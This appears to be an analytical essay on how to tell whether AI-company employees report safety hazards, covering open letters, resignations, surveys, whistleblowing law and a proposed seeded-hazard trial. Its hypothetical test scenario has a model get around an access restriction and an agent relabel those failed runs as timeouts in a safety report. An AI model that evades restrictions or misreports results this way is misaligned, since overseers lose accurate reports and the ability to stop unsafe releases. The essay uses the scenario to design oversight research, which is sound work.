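No AI company appears to have published a test of how its staff behave when they find a hazard. The available evidence is mostly what some staff have done in public, such as signing letters, resigning and talking to reporters. Whether someone does these things depends partly on their disposition, but also on whether they have the opportunity and what they would risk, which depends heavily on whether management approves. An act is good evidence of willingness to escalate only if a less willing person in the same position would probably not have done it.

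### The "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad agreements not to criticize it. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). OpenAI quickly apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. In one of the AI industry's clearest cases of someone risking money to speak freely, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had left without signing before the apology, expecting to lose about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

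A few weeks later, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed.

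Six of the eight former employees signed by name, while all four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The only current employee who gave a name worked at Google DeepMind. The four at OpenAI had more to lose than the people who had left, so they were not necessarily more timid. They also had reason to doubt that objecting would work. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, describes a pattern in which idealistic employees at technology companies speak out and then have their team broken up.

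### A statement the bosses signed too

On July 28, 2026, a much larger group published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies building advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By August 2 it had 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories warned that AI systems which automate AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that work.

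Anthropic engineers who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, Dario Amodei. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists him among the signatories, along with several of his cofounders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. These leaders' signatures don't amount to a corporate endorsement, but staff could reasonably infer that signing would not get them into trouble. Anthropic and OpenAI had already endorsed an option to slow or pause development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies on safety. Both did so on the condition that rivals in several countries stop at the same time, under terms that everyone could verify.

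The request was also easy for an employer to accept, because the signatories were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

A signature is therefore weak evidence about the signer. Suppose 20 percent of a company's researchers would escalate a serious concern against their manager's wishes. If 90 percent of those researchers signed, and 60 percent of the others did too, then about 27 percent of the signatories would be willing to escalate. In this invented example, the employer learns little from a signature because most of the researchers who wouldn't escalate also signed. A missing signature is no more informative, since a researcher might have thought the statement too weak to be worth signing.

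The 190 people who signed between the first day and August 2 had even less to fear, because more than a thousand colleagues had already signed. Whoever drafted the statement and approached colleagues before anyone famous had signed took a bigger risk. Signing may also have taken more nerve at companies whose leaders had not signed.

The statement is better evidence of what people believe. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, found it striking that so many employees of bitter rivals agreed. The statement may also make it easier to object later, because an engineer who wants to delay an experiment can now point to the chief executive's signature.

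### Resigning, and agreeing from inside

On September 7, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it as responsibly. He urged other AI researchers, including his former colleagues, to call for different conditions.

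His managers had presumably not encouraged this, and he also gave up his job, so it is much better evidence of disposition than a signature on a popular statement. It is hard to say how much he gave up, because an experienced AI researcher can usually find other well-paid work, and he may have kept the shares he had earned in a company preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

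Resigning is also different from escalating. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished in 1970 between "exit," in which a dissatisfied member leaves an organization, and "voice," in which the member stays and objects. Coxon left and objected at the same time, but Nolan does not report whether he had first taken his concerns to anyone senior. His complaint was about the company's whole strategy, which no safety officer could have resolved, so we can infer little from it about how he would have handled a strange entry in a log.

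Coxon's description of Anthropic resembles what Widder and his colleagues heard from software engineers. Coxon described colleagues who had plenty of what Rest calls moral sensitivity but continued their work because of competition. This is one former employee's opinion, but two people who still worked there publicly confirmed parts of it.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems. He said he was speaking only for himself.

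Both posts are good examples of candor, because they contained specific and unwelcome information from people in a position to know, a few weeks before the company expected to sell shares to the public. They are weaker evidence of courage, because Amodei had been saying similar things and, in Nolan's account, neither man agreed with the part of Coxon's post most likely to offend an employer, the claim that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

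Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Perhaps people worry more as they learn more. But senior people may also feel freer to admit being worried, in which case Marks would underestimate how worried junior employees are.

### Unnamed sources on unreleased models

In November 2026 the news site Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), many employees had stopped believing that their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models. Researchers and other employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

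OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. An outsider can't tell whether that delay happened because an engineer argued for it or because managers had already planned it.

Mills's sources, who were accusing their own executives, were anonymous. More than a thousand people had signed the July statement by name, but they were joining their executives in a request to Washington. One would expect this difference if personal risk and management approval largely determine who speaks openly. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups may have contained different people, and reporters often offer anonymity by default.

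Anonymity reduces the risk of talking to a reporter but does not remove it, since an employee who describes an unreleased model may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. Some of the sources therefore probably took a real risk, though others did not work at either company. The report doesn't establish whether the employees had raised their fears with executives before talking to Axios, although the internal debates suggest that some people were speaking up. It also doesn't show how common such fears are, because a reporter writing about worried employees will look for them.

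### Surveys of AI workers

A survey could in principle reach the people who never sign, resign or talk to reporters. In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, Mousicos (2026) reports that 82 percent of AI workers surveyed had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. Fifty-four percent said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40 percent fear of losing equity.

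The figures come from Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm with a commercial interest in numbers that journalists will repeat. The firm had been in the news shortly before for misleading journalists. Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports that Maggie Harrison Dupré, a Futurism reporter, discovered the agency had pitched stories through more than a dozen invented publicists. One publicist's photograph still had the watermark of a website that generates artificial faces, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026). The agency's founder said the identities came with email accounts that the agency had bought a few months earlier as a temporary measure, but journalists found similar pitches from 2025.

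The survey may still be sound, but this is a good reason not to take its figures on trust. Without knowing the number of respondents, how the agency recruited them and the exact wording of the question, readers cannot use the 82 percent figure to estimate how often AI workers stay silent about safety.

Even a careful survey would have trouble with this question. The survey, as Mousicos describes it, covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy," so it would count someone who doubted a sales claim about a chatbot and said nothing. It also recorded whether respondents had ever stayed silent. Suppose every worker has had ten occasions to raise a concern, with an 84 percent chance of speaking up each time. About 83 percent would still have stayed silent at least once, and about 49 percent more than once. These figures are close to the survey's, so its results are consistent with a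 workforce that usually speaks up.

Other surveys measure opinions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinions can be a poor guide to conduct, as the meat studies showed, and a researcher who favors a slowdown in general may still rush a particular experiment.

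A survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns to protect whistleblowers in AI, is more relevant. AIWI developed it with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks them what concerns they could raise, what stops them, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which channels they can use. The core questions take five minutes, and respondents don't have to say where they work. AIWI includes questions about small details that only an insider would know, to keep outsiders from distorting the results.

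AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have released any results by early December 2026. The answers about barriers will probably be more useful than any percentage, because employees who have had a bad experience have more reason to take part. Cautious employees may also stay away, since they could well notice that AIWI promises to collect no metadata but says on the same page that it monitors metadata about how people complete the survey.

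### Company channels for raising concerns

OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns (2026) forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. Employees can also go to a manager, human resources, or the compliance or legal team, or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous phone and web service. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle possible violations, and some issues may reach the board's audit committee. Employees may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

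Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticizes OpenAI for running its channels for raising concerns through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint became a lawsuit. Staff may have similar doubts. Less than two months after OpenAI introduced the Integrity Line in April 2024, four of its employees anonymously signed a public letter asking for a better system.

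Of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute scored all nine from 0 to 10 on 29 features, using public documents and private answers from some companies. The table shows the four highest-scoring companies on some of those features.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
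| Anonymous reporting that allows a two-way exchange | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Protection for going public as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Written acknowledgment within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to appeal the outcome | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Regular training for staff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Watching for retaliation for a year afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
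| Tracking how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The other five companies averaged 1.0 or less. The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a zero can mean either that a company lacks the feature or that it has not disclosed it.

Some of these details could decide whether a report succeeds. If an engineer anonymously reports a suspicious log and the investigator cannot write back to ask which log it was, the investigation may stop. If the concern is about an executive, the engineer needs a way to report it without going through that executive.

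A company with a good policy can still have a bad record. Meta's score is not far below the other three, but the institute's reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

The index also includes the case of Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI executive who opposed a planned feature for erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, citing sexual discrimination, which she has denied. Outsiders cannot judge which account is right, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either. Some of those colleagues may have concluded that opposing a product could get them fired, even if the company had a legitimate reason to fire her.

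### What the law protects

Most of the people in these episodes work for companies based in California, where state law has long protected employees who report a violation of the law, either inside the company or to the government. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* considers this the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies, but points out a serious gap. The law does not protect an employee who reports a grave danger to public safety if the danger involves no violation of the law.

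SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, partly closes the gap. It protects certain employees who report to the authorities that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois's SB 315 has similar provisions.

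SB 53 defines its terms narrowly. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A false police tip falls far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. A product engineer who finds something much worse may not be a covered employee, and would then have to rely on the older law and show that the company had probably broken some rule.

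In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies an existing directive on whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the act. Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* gives August 2026 as the start of this protection. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and it can protect someone who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. Like the older California law, it protects reports of breaches of law, so a danger that no rule forbids may not qualify. It is also of limited use to researchers in San Francisco or London.

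These laws can reduce the personal risk of escalating a concern, but winning a retaliation case can still take an employee two difficult years. If reporting becomes safe and routine, more people will do it, including some who would never have taken a risk. That would better protect the public, but it would also make a report weaker evidence of the reporter's courage.

### Few reports can mean safety or silence

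To show that its staff speak up, a company might count the concerns they report. The count depends on both the number of hazards staff encounter and the share they report, so neither can be worked out from the count alone. If staff at one laboratory encounter 10 hazards in a year and report all of them, and staff at another encounter 100 and report 10, both laboratories count 10 reports.

Trends in the number of reports are just as ambiguous. Suppose staff encounter 40 hazards and report a quarter of them, making 10 reports. If the company then halves the number of hazards and staff report twice the share, it will still receive 10 reports, and the improvement won't show up in the count. A fall to five reports could mean that only five hazards remain and staff report them all, or that all 40 remain and staff are half as likely to report them as before.

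Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, ran into this problem in hospitals in the 1990s. She expected nursing teams with better leadership to make fewer medication errors, but those teams had more recorded errors. A research assistant who did not know the error rates then observed and interviewed staff in the study's eight units. The units where people seemed most open about mistakes were largely the ones with the most recorded errors, which suggests that the better teams had been hiding fewer of them. Eight units is a very small sample, but the result shows that ranking teams by reported errors can place better teams below worse ones.

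The *AI Safety Index* reviewers had a similar difficulty with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had no publicly reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation. Some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate, while others gave some weight to the absence of incidents. The first group had the better argument, because a company would have no public cases if its managers were excellent or if its staff were too frightened to talk. The index's description of good practice includes few public leaks because problems are solved internally, but an outsider can't tell from the lack of leaks whether they were solved.

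Known whistleblowers are a misleading sample too. AIWI examined six cases with publicly identified whistleblowers and found that all six had tried internal channels before going outside. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission data showing that three-quarters of the people who received awards for tips about financial misconduct had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organizations.

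These findings suggest that people who escalate usually raise their concerns internally first, and that companies often get a chance to act before outsiders hear anything. They cannot show how often internal channels fail, because studying whistleblowers misses both engineers whose managers fixed the problem and those who gave up after the first conversation.

The Future of Life Institute recommends that companies publish more than a total, including the topics staff raise, the action that followed, the share of anonymous reports, and how satisfied the people who made the reports were. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen already publish whistleblowing statistics every year. These details would help, but a rising share of anonymous reports could mean that staff are more afraid or only that more of them have heard of the hotline. Nobody can tell from a log of reports how many hazards staff noticed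 but didn't report, or how many they never noticed.

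## What study would show it in an AI company

In a *seeded-hazard exercise*, a company places safety problems in realistic work to see who notices and reports them. Because the company planted the hazards, it knows how many there were to find. It can also record who noticed, who told a colleague and who took the problem further, none of which it can learn by counting reports. Researchers have run similar tests on doctors, office workers and the reviewers of scientific papers, and their experience suggests how AI companies could run one and what could go wrong.

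### Outcomes from weakest to strongest

Evaluators can judge a program for AI researchers by at least six kinds of outcome. The table starts with the one that reveals least about how researchers behave at work.

| Outcome | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the course | Whether staff found it useful or dull | Whether they learned anything |
| Knowledge | Whether they know the incident policy | Whether they would recognize an incident |
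| Scenario answers | Whether they can work out what to do once someone has described the problem | Whether they would notice it unprompted, or act when acting is costly |
| Colleagues' ratings | How they usually behave around other people | What they do in rare situations that colleagues haven't seen |
| Conduct in a seeded-hazard exercise | Whether they notice and report a known problem in their own work | Whether they would do the same with a different hazard or higher stakes |
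| Conduct in real incidents | What they did when it mattered | How many others missed a similar hazard, or whether training made the difference |

Many evaluations stop at the third row. Mumford (2017), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Training*, explains that evaluators of research-ethics courses give people written scenarios instead of measuring real misconduct, partly because misconduct is rare and partly because measuring it raises ethical problems. Asking people what they did in the past is not much better, because anyone who never noticed a problem can't report it.

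Scenario answers can be very misleading. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (Sylvia, Xue and colleagues, 2017) describes 274 visits to doctors by mock patients, local people trained to present the symptoms of tuberculosis. The doctors took them for real patients. Interviewers later gave the village and township doctors the same case as an exercise. These doctors handled it correctly 81 percent of the time in the exercise, but 45 percentage points less often with the mock patients. Lack of time probably wasn't the reason, since on average only about one other patient was waiting. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports an even wider gap in Delhi, where doctors chose the right tests 62 percentage points more often in the exercise than in practice. If engineers behaved like the Chinese doctors, a company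 that trusted scenario answers would expect about 80 percent of them to act on a hazard, but only about 36 percent would.

Real incidents are the most important evidence, but it is hard to use them to test whether training works. The University of Oklahoma gives a two-day course on research ethics to about 600 graduate students a year. Mumford reports that after the course began, the graduate dean received fewer false complaints of misconduct and heard about serious cases sooner, and that the people who reported those cases had taken the course. The first two findings are encouraging, but the third means little, because every student with a stipend takes the course, so most students who report anything will have taken it. The university also had no comparison group, and Mumford helped develop the program.

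A planted hazard allows a fairer comparison because everyone faces the same problem. The exercise can then be checked against real incidents. If people who escalate planted flaws are no more likely than others to escalate real ones, the exercise is measuring the wrong thing.

### Mock patients, fake scams and planted errors

*Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes an Indian trial in which researchers randomly chose which informal health providers to train. They didn't tell the trainers which illnesses the mock patients would present, so the trainers couldn't teach to the test. The training increased correct treatment but did not reduce unnecessary medicines. An AI trial should likewise keep its planted flaws secret from whoever teaches the course. But researchers have not yet validated the use of mock patients for repeated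 visits to the same doctor. Similarly, an exercise that lasts an afternoon can't show whether an engineer would keep pressing a concern for weeks.

In simulated phishing, many employers send their staff fake scam emails and record who clicks on the links. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month trial, the closest precedent for testing training and changed routines together. A large company randomly assigned 14,733 employees to 12 combinations of warnings, training and feedback, and sent each employee eight fake emails. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times. An equally large group who saw a short warning above the email clicked 1,427 times, and another who saw a detailed warning clicked 1,289 times.

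Training had the opposite effect. Half the employees saw a training page whenever they fell for a fake email, and that half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so a false sense of security is a plausible but unproven explanation.

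In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of a health care organization in San Diego and found that training had a small benefit. Trained staff fell for phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. The topic of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. A company that planted a subtle flaw before a course and an obvious one afterwards could easily mistake the difference in difficulty for improvement, so it would need an untrained group facing the same flaws at the same time.

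These trials suggest that changing what people see at the moment of decision works better than teaching them beforehand. However, the training was weak. In San Diego, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. The company that Lain and colleagues studied put the warnings only on the fake emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. The results also may not apply to staying silent about a hazard, which can be a deliberate choice to avoid trouble with a superior rather than a lapse of attention like clicking on a link.

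A test that plants errors in scientific manuscripts is closer to what an AI company would need. One medical journal sent reviewers papers with nine major deliberate errors. Reviewers who had taken a short training course found about three of them and untrained reviewers about two, even though all of them knew the papers were part of a study. Six months after the training, the trained reviewers no longer did better. Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. A trial therefore needs a one-year follow-up, because one that stopped after a few weeks could miss a later decline.

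### Supervising AI agents

The exercise should resemble the work AI researchers do now, much of which has become supervision of AI. Claude writes 90 percent of Anthropic's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's model research and development in August, up from zero in February. Leading meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company that month. Anthropic plans to publish such measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), so a trial's designers could keep the task up to date.

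Delegating tests to AI agents changes what each part of safety-conscious judgment requires. Caution, for example, becomes partly a matter of choosing what to check. Engineers know where the tests they write are weak, but an engineer who reads an agent's summary of 200 tests has to decide which logs to open and may never see the weak test.

Deference becomes a problem too, because the agent is often right. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude and human researchers each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice came out ahead 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent in November 2025. A researcher who has often seen the agent be right has good reason to trust its next summary. Questioning an agent doesn't endanger anyone's career, but it takes time, and the agent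 will usually have been right.

In a suitable task, each participant might supervise several agents that have tested a new model and drafted a safety report. The release meeting is in three hours. The agents report in the draft that the model behaved safely in all 188 completed runs and that 12 others timed out. The logs show that the model got around an access restriction in those 12 runs, and that an agent then stopped the runs and labeled them as timeouts. The true failure rate is 12 out of 200, or 6 percent.

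A researcher plays the release manager over the company's chat system. If the participant mentions the problem, the manager replies that it is probably a logging error and can wait until after the launch. The researchers record whether the participant opened the logs (caution), corrected the draft (candor), told the manager (speaking up), and then took the problem to someone with the power to delay the release (escalation). They need all four measures to tell why escalation rises. If it rises only because more people open the logs, the program has improved their attention but not their willingness to oppose a manager.

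### An illustrative trial and its size

The trial described here is invented, and its numbers are assumptions. It assigns whole teams at random, within each company, to one of four arms:

- **Training.** Staff spend two days practicing how to check agents' work and challenge a manager, with follow-up sessions for three months.
- **Changed routines.** Each release has a safety officer outside the launch team, who must answer concerns in writing, and managers may not count a justified delay against anyone.
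- **Both.**
- **Neither.** These teams get the training after the trial ends.

All members of a team must go into the same arm of the study because colleagues share routines and talk about courses. But each person has to review a separate report alone, because a team of eight reviewing one report together would produce one result instead of eight.

Suppose that 30 percent of people escalate the flaw when their team has had neither program, and that the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 45 percent in one of the other arms. By the usual standards, the trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of that size (its *power*), and only a 5 percent chance of finding a difference in either direction when there is none. Those standards correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the number of people per arm, where *p* is the average of the two rates, 0.375:

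*n* = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.45 − 0.30)²

*n* = 2 × 0.375 × 0.625 × 7.84 / 0.0225 ≈ 163

That would be enough if everyone behaved independently, but members of a team behave similarly. They have the same lead and may have seen the same colleague praised or punished for objecting. Eight people from one team therefore provide less information than eight from different teams. With a within-team correlation of 0.1, the sample has to be 1.7 times as large (1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1). That makes about 277 people per arm, or 35 teams of eight. The four arms together need 140 teams and 1,120 people.

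This may be optimistic. If the correlation within teams were 0.3, each arm would need 64 teams. If the true rise were only from 30 to 35 percent, each arm would need about 2,340 people even with a correlation of 0.1. Testing whether training works better in teams with changed routines also takes more people, because it compares two uncertain differences. Detecting a 15-point gap between them would take roughly twice as many teams as the basic trial.

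Few AI companies could find 140 teams that do suitable work, and a company that enrolled nearly all its researchers could hardly keep the exercise secret. The result might also depend on the company's managers, because the new routines might add nothing where managers already welcome objections but make a large difference elsewhere. Enrolling 20 teams at each of seven companies would provide enough teams, make the exercise easier to keep secret, and make the result less dependent on one company's managers. Employers have cooperated in this way before. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 1,300 employees of 20 organizations over 12 months of simulated phishing. AI companies are fierce rivals, however, and would have to trust an outside group with embarrassing results.

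### What each view predicts

The researchers should publish their predictions before planting the first flaw, because almost any result can be made to fit a favorite theory afterwards. The four views predict different patterns:

| View | First exercise | One year later | After moving to a team or employer without the new routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach it | Training raises escalation, with or without new routines | Most of the gain remains | Trained people still escalate more |
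| Change the workplace | New routines raise escalation, and training alone does little | The gain lasts as long as managers keep the routines | The gain disappears |
| Select for it | People who did well in tests before the trial escalate more in every arm, and neither program changes much | The same people escalate again | They still do |
| Rely on rules | Many people in every arm miss the flaw or let it go, but an automatic check catches it | The check still works | Protection depends on whether the new employer has the check |

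If only the teams with both programs improved, neither teaching nor a better workplace would be enough alone. That result would fit Hafferty and Franks's view that a curriculum has to work within a broader culture. The Cruesses could reasonably object that a two-day course is a poor test of their view, since they expect an identity to form over years. A failed course would count against short courses, but the trial would need an arm with long-term mentoring to test whether longer training works.

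To test the effect of selection, the study would need to measure people before the programs begin. In the months beforehand, everyone could take a hazard-spotting test and face two or three planted flaws. One flaw would not be enough, because the first exercise poorly predicted the second among the respiratory therapy students in Alberta. If these early results predicted later escalation much better than a person's assigned group did, companies would have a reason to spend more on hiring.

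The researchers can test the case for rules without adding another arm. They could run an automatic check on every report in the trial, keep the results hidden, and count how many flaws it would have stopped. A check that looked for unsafe actions in runs labeled as timeouts would catch the flaw described above every time. Whoever designs the check must not know what the flaws will be, for the same reason that the Indian trainers did not know which illnesses they were preparing people for. Otherwise the trial would overstate how well the check works against new hazards.

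The best existing evidence on people who change workplaces favors the workplace view. Kwan and colleagues describe Indian doctors who worked in both public and private clinics. The same doctor, seeing the same mock patient, was more likely to give correct treatment at the private clinic. On a checklist of recommended questions and examinations, these doctors were among the worst in the sample at their public clinics and among the best at their private ones. In another study, mock patients in China had a sore throat that did not require antibiotics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 85 percent of the patients, but to only 14 percent when the patient planned to buy any medicine elsewhere, so that the doctor could not profit from the sale. These doctors' knowledge did not change from one patient to the next. But the studies concern effort and money, and a doctor who orders a test doesn't have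 to defy anyone.

The same comparison would be difficult in AI. If 15 percent of the 1,120 participants changed employers within a year, 168 people would have moved, about half of them trained. The margin of error on the difference between trained and untrained movers would be about 14 percentage points either way, nearly as large as the effect the trial is designed to detect. People who move are also not typical, particularly if training makes frustrated employees more likely to resign. Randomly moving volunteers between teams within a company would be a fairer test, but it would not show what happens when someone joins a rival.

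### Spotting the test

An exercise fails if people recognize it as a test. In China, only 9 of 243 doctors said afterwards that they had suspected a mock patient, and 6 gave descriptions that matched one. AI researchers would be harder to fool, since they can search file histories and ask a colleague whether the release is real. An agent might find the planted flaw and point it out, and the exercise would then no longer test the person. Whoever runs the study would have to replay recorded agent sessions, or at least confirm beforehand that the agents overlook the flaw.

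They should ask every participant afterwards whether anything seemed staged, then check whether the result changes when they exclude those who guessed. They also need several flaws of similar difficulty, used equally in all four arms. The one-year follow-up needs a new kind of flaw, because anyone who remembers the 12 false timeouts will check timeouts the next time.

If the company plants many flaws, staff who see a real hazard might assume it is another exercise and wait for someone to announce the answer. A few exercises a year would be safer than one a month, and the company should tell staff to treat every hazard as real. The people who decide on the release must receive the report with the true results.

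### False alarms

A program can raise escalation by making people object to everything. Each participant should also review a sound report, in which the 12 timeouts are real. Suppose training raised the escalation rate from 30 to 45 percent for the flawed report and from 5 to 20 percent for the sound one. Participants would have become more willing to object but worse at telling flawed reports from sound ones. Because serious flaws are rare in practice, most of the extra objections would be needless.

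The trial of manuscript reviewers shows why the study needs the sound report. Between 84 and 92 percent of trained reviewers recommended rejecting a flawed paper, compared with 76 percent of untrained ones. All the papers contained serious errors, so we can't tell whether training made the reviewers more discerning or only harsher.

How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on how much work it takes to check them. Employees in the trial by Lain and colleagues reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise. Of these, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or newsletters. But software sorted most of the reports, and the company's staff had to examine only about 1.5 a day. A concern about an AI release will often take an expert several hours to check, so a safety officer could not handle such concerns with so little work.

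### Consent, data and retaliation

The exercise requires deception, which earlier studies have handled in different ways. Employees in the two large phishing trials knew that their employers sometimes sent fake emails, but Lain and colleagues say the company neither asked for consent to their trial nor explained it afterwards. The Chinese doctors agreed in advance to a visit from a mock patient "at some point in the next six months." Advance consent is a better model for AI companies because it lets people choose whether to take part without revealing the date. However, it may make everyone more watchful for a while, which would raise escalation in all four arms and could hide some of the difference between them. Participants should get a full explanation soon after each exercise, as long as it doesn't spoil the test for others.

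Some deceptions are too disruptive to use. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, the company canceled one fake email, which imitated a fraud involving its chief executive, because it caused confusion. An AI company would face the same risk if it tested the effect of hierarchy in the most realistic way, with a false order from a real director.

In both phishing trials, the employer held the individual data and gave the outside researchers anonymous records. The company assured Lain and colleagues that it would not use the data to assess performance, and Ho and colleagues report that staff had a similar promise about their jobs. AI researchers might reasonably want more than a promise, since the trial would identify who had let a dangerous model through and who had gone over a manager's head. A university or other outside body should hold the names and give each company only the totals for each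 arm. Before the trial begins, the companies should agree in writing that the people running it can publish whatever they find.

CREST's *Phishing your staff*, on the psychological effects of fake scam emails, warns that fear of punishment can breed mistrust and stop people from reporting real incidents. A badly run trial could therefore discourage the conduct it was meant to measure. Having a researcher play the release manager gives participants some protection, because no real manager loses face when they escalate. But it also makes escalating easier than in real life, where the manager may decide the participant's next promotion. Escalations will not always stay secret, since participants may have told a teammate or a real safety officer. So for at least a year afterwards, the outside body could compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who escalated with those of people who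 did not, without telling the employer who was in which group.
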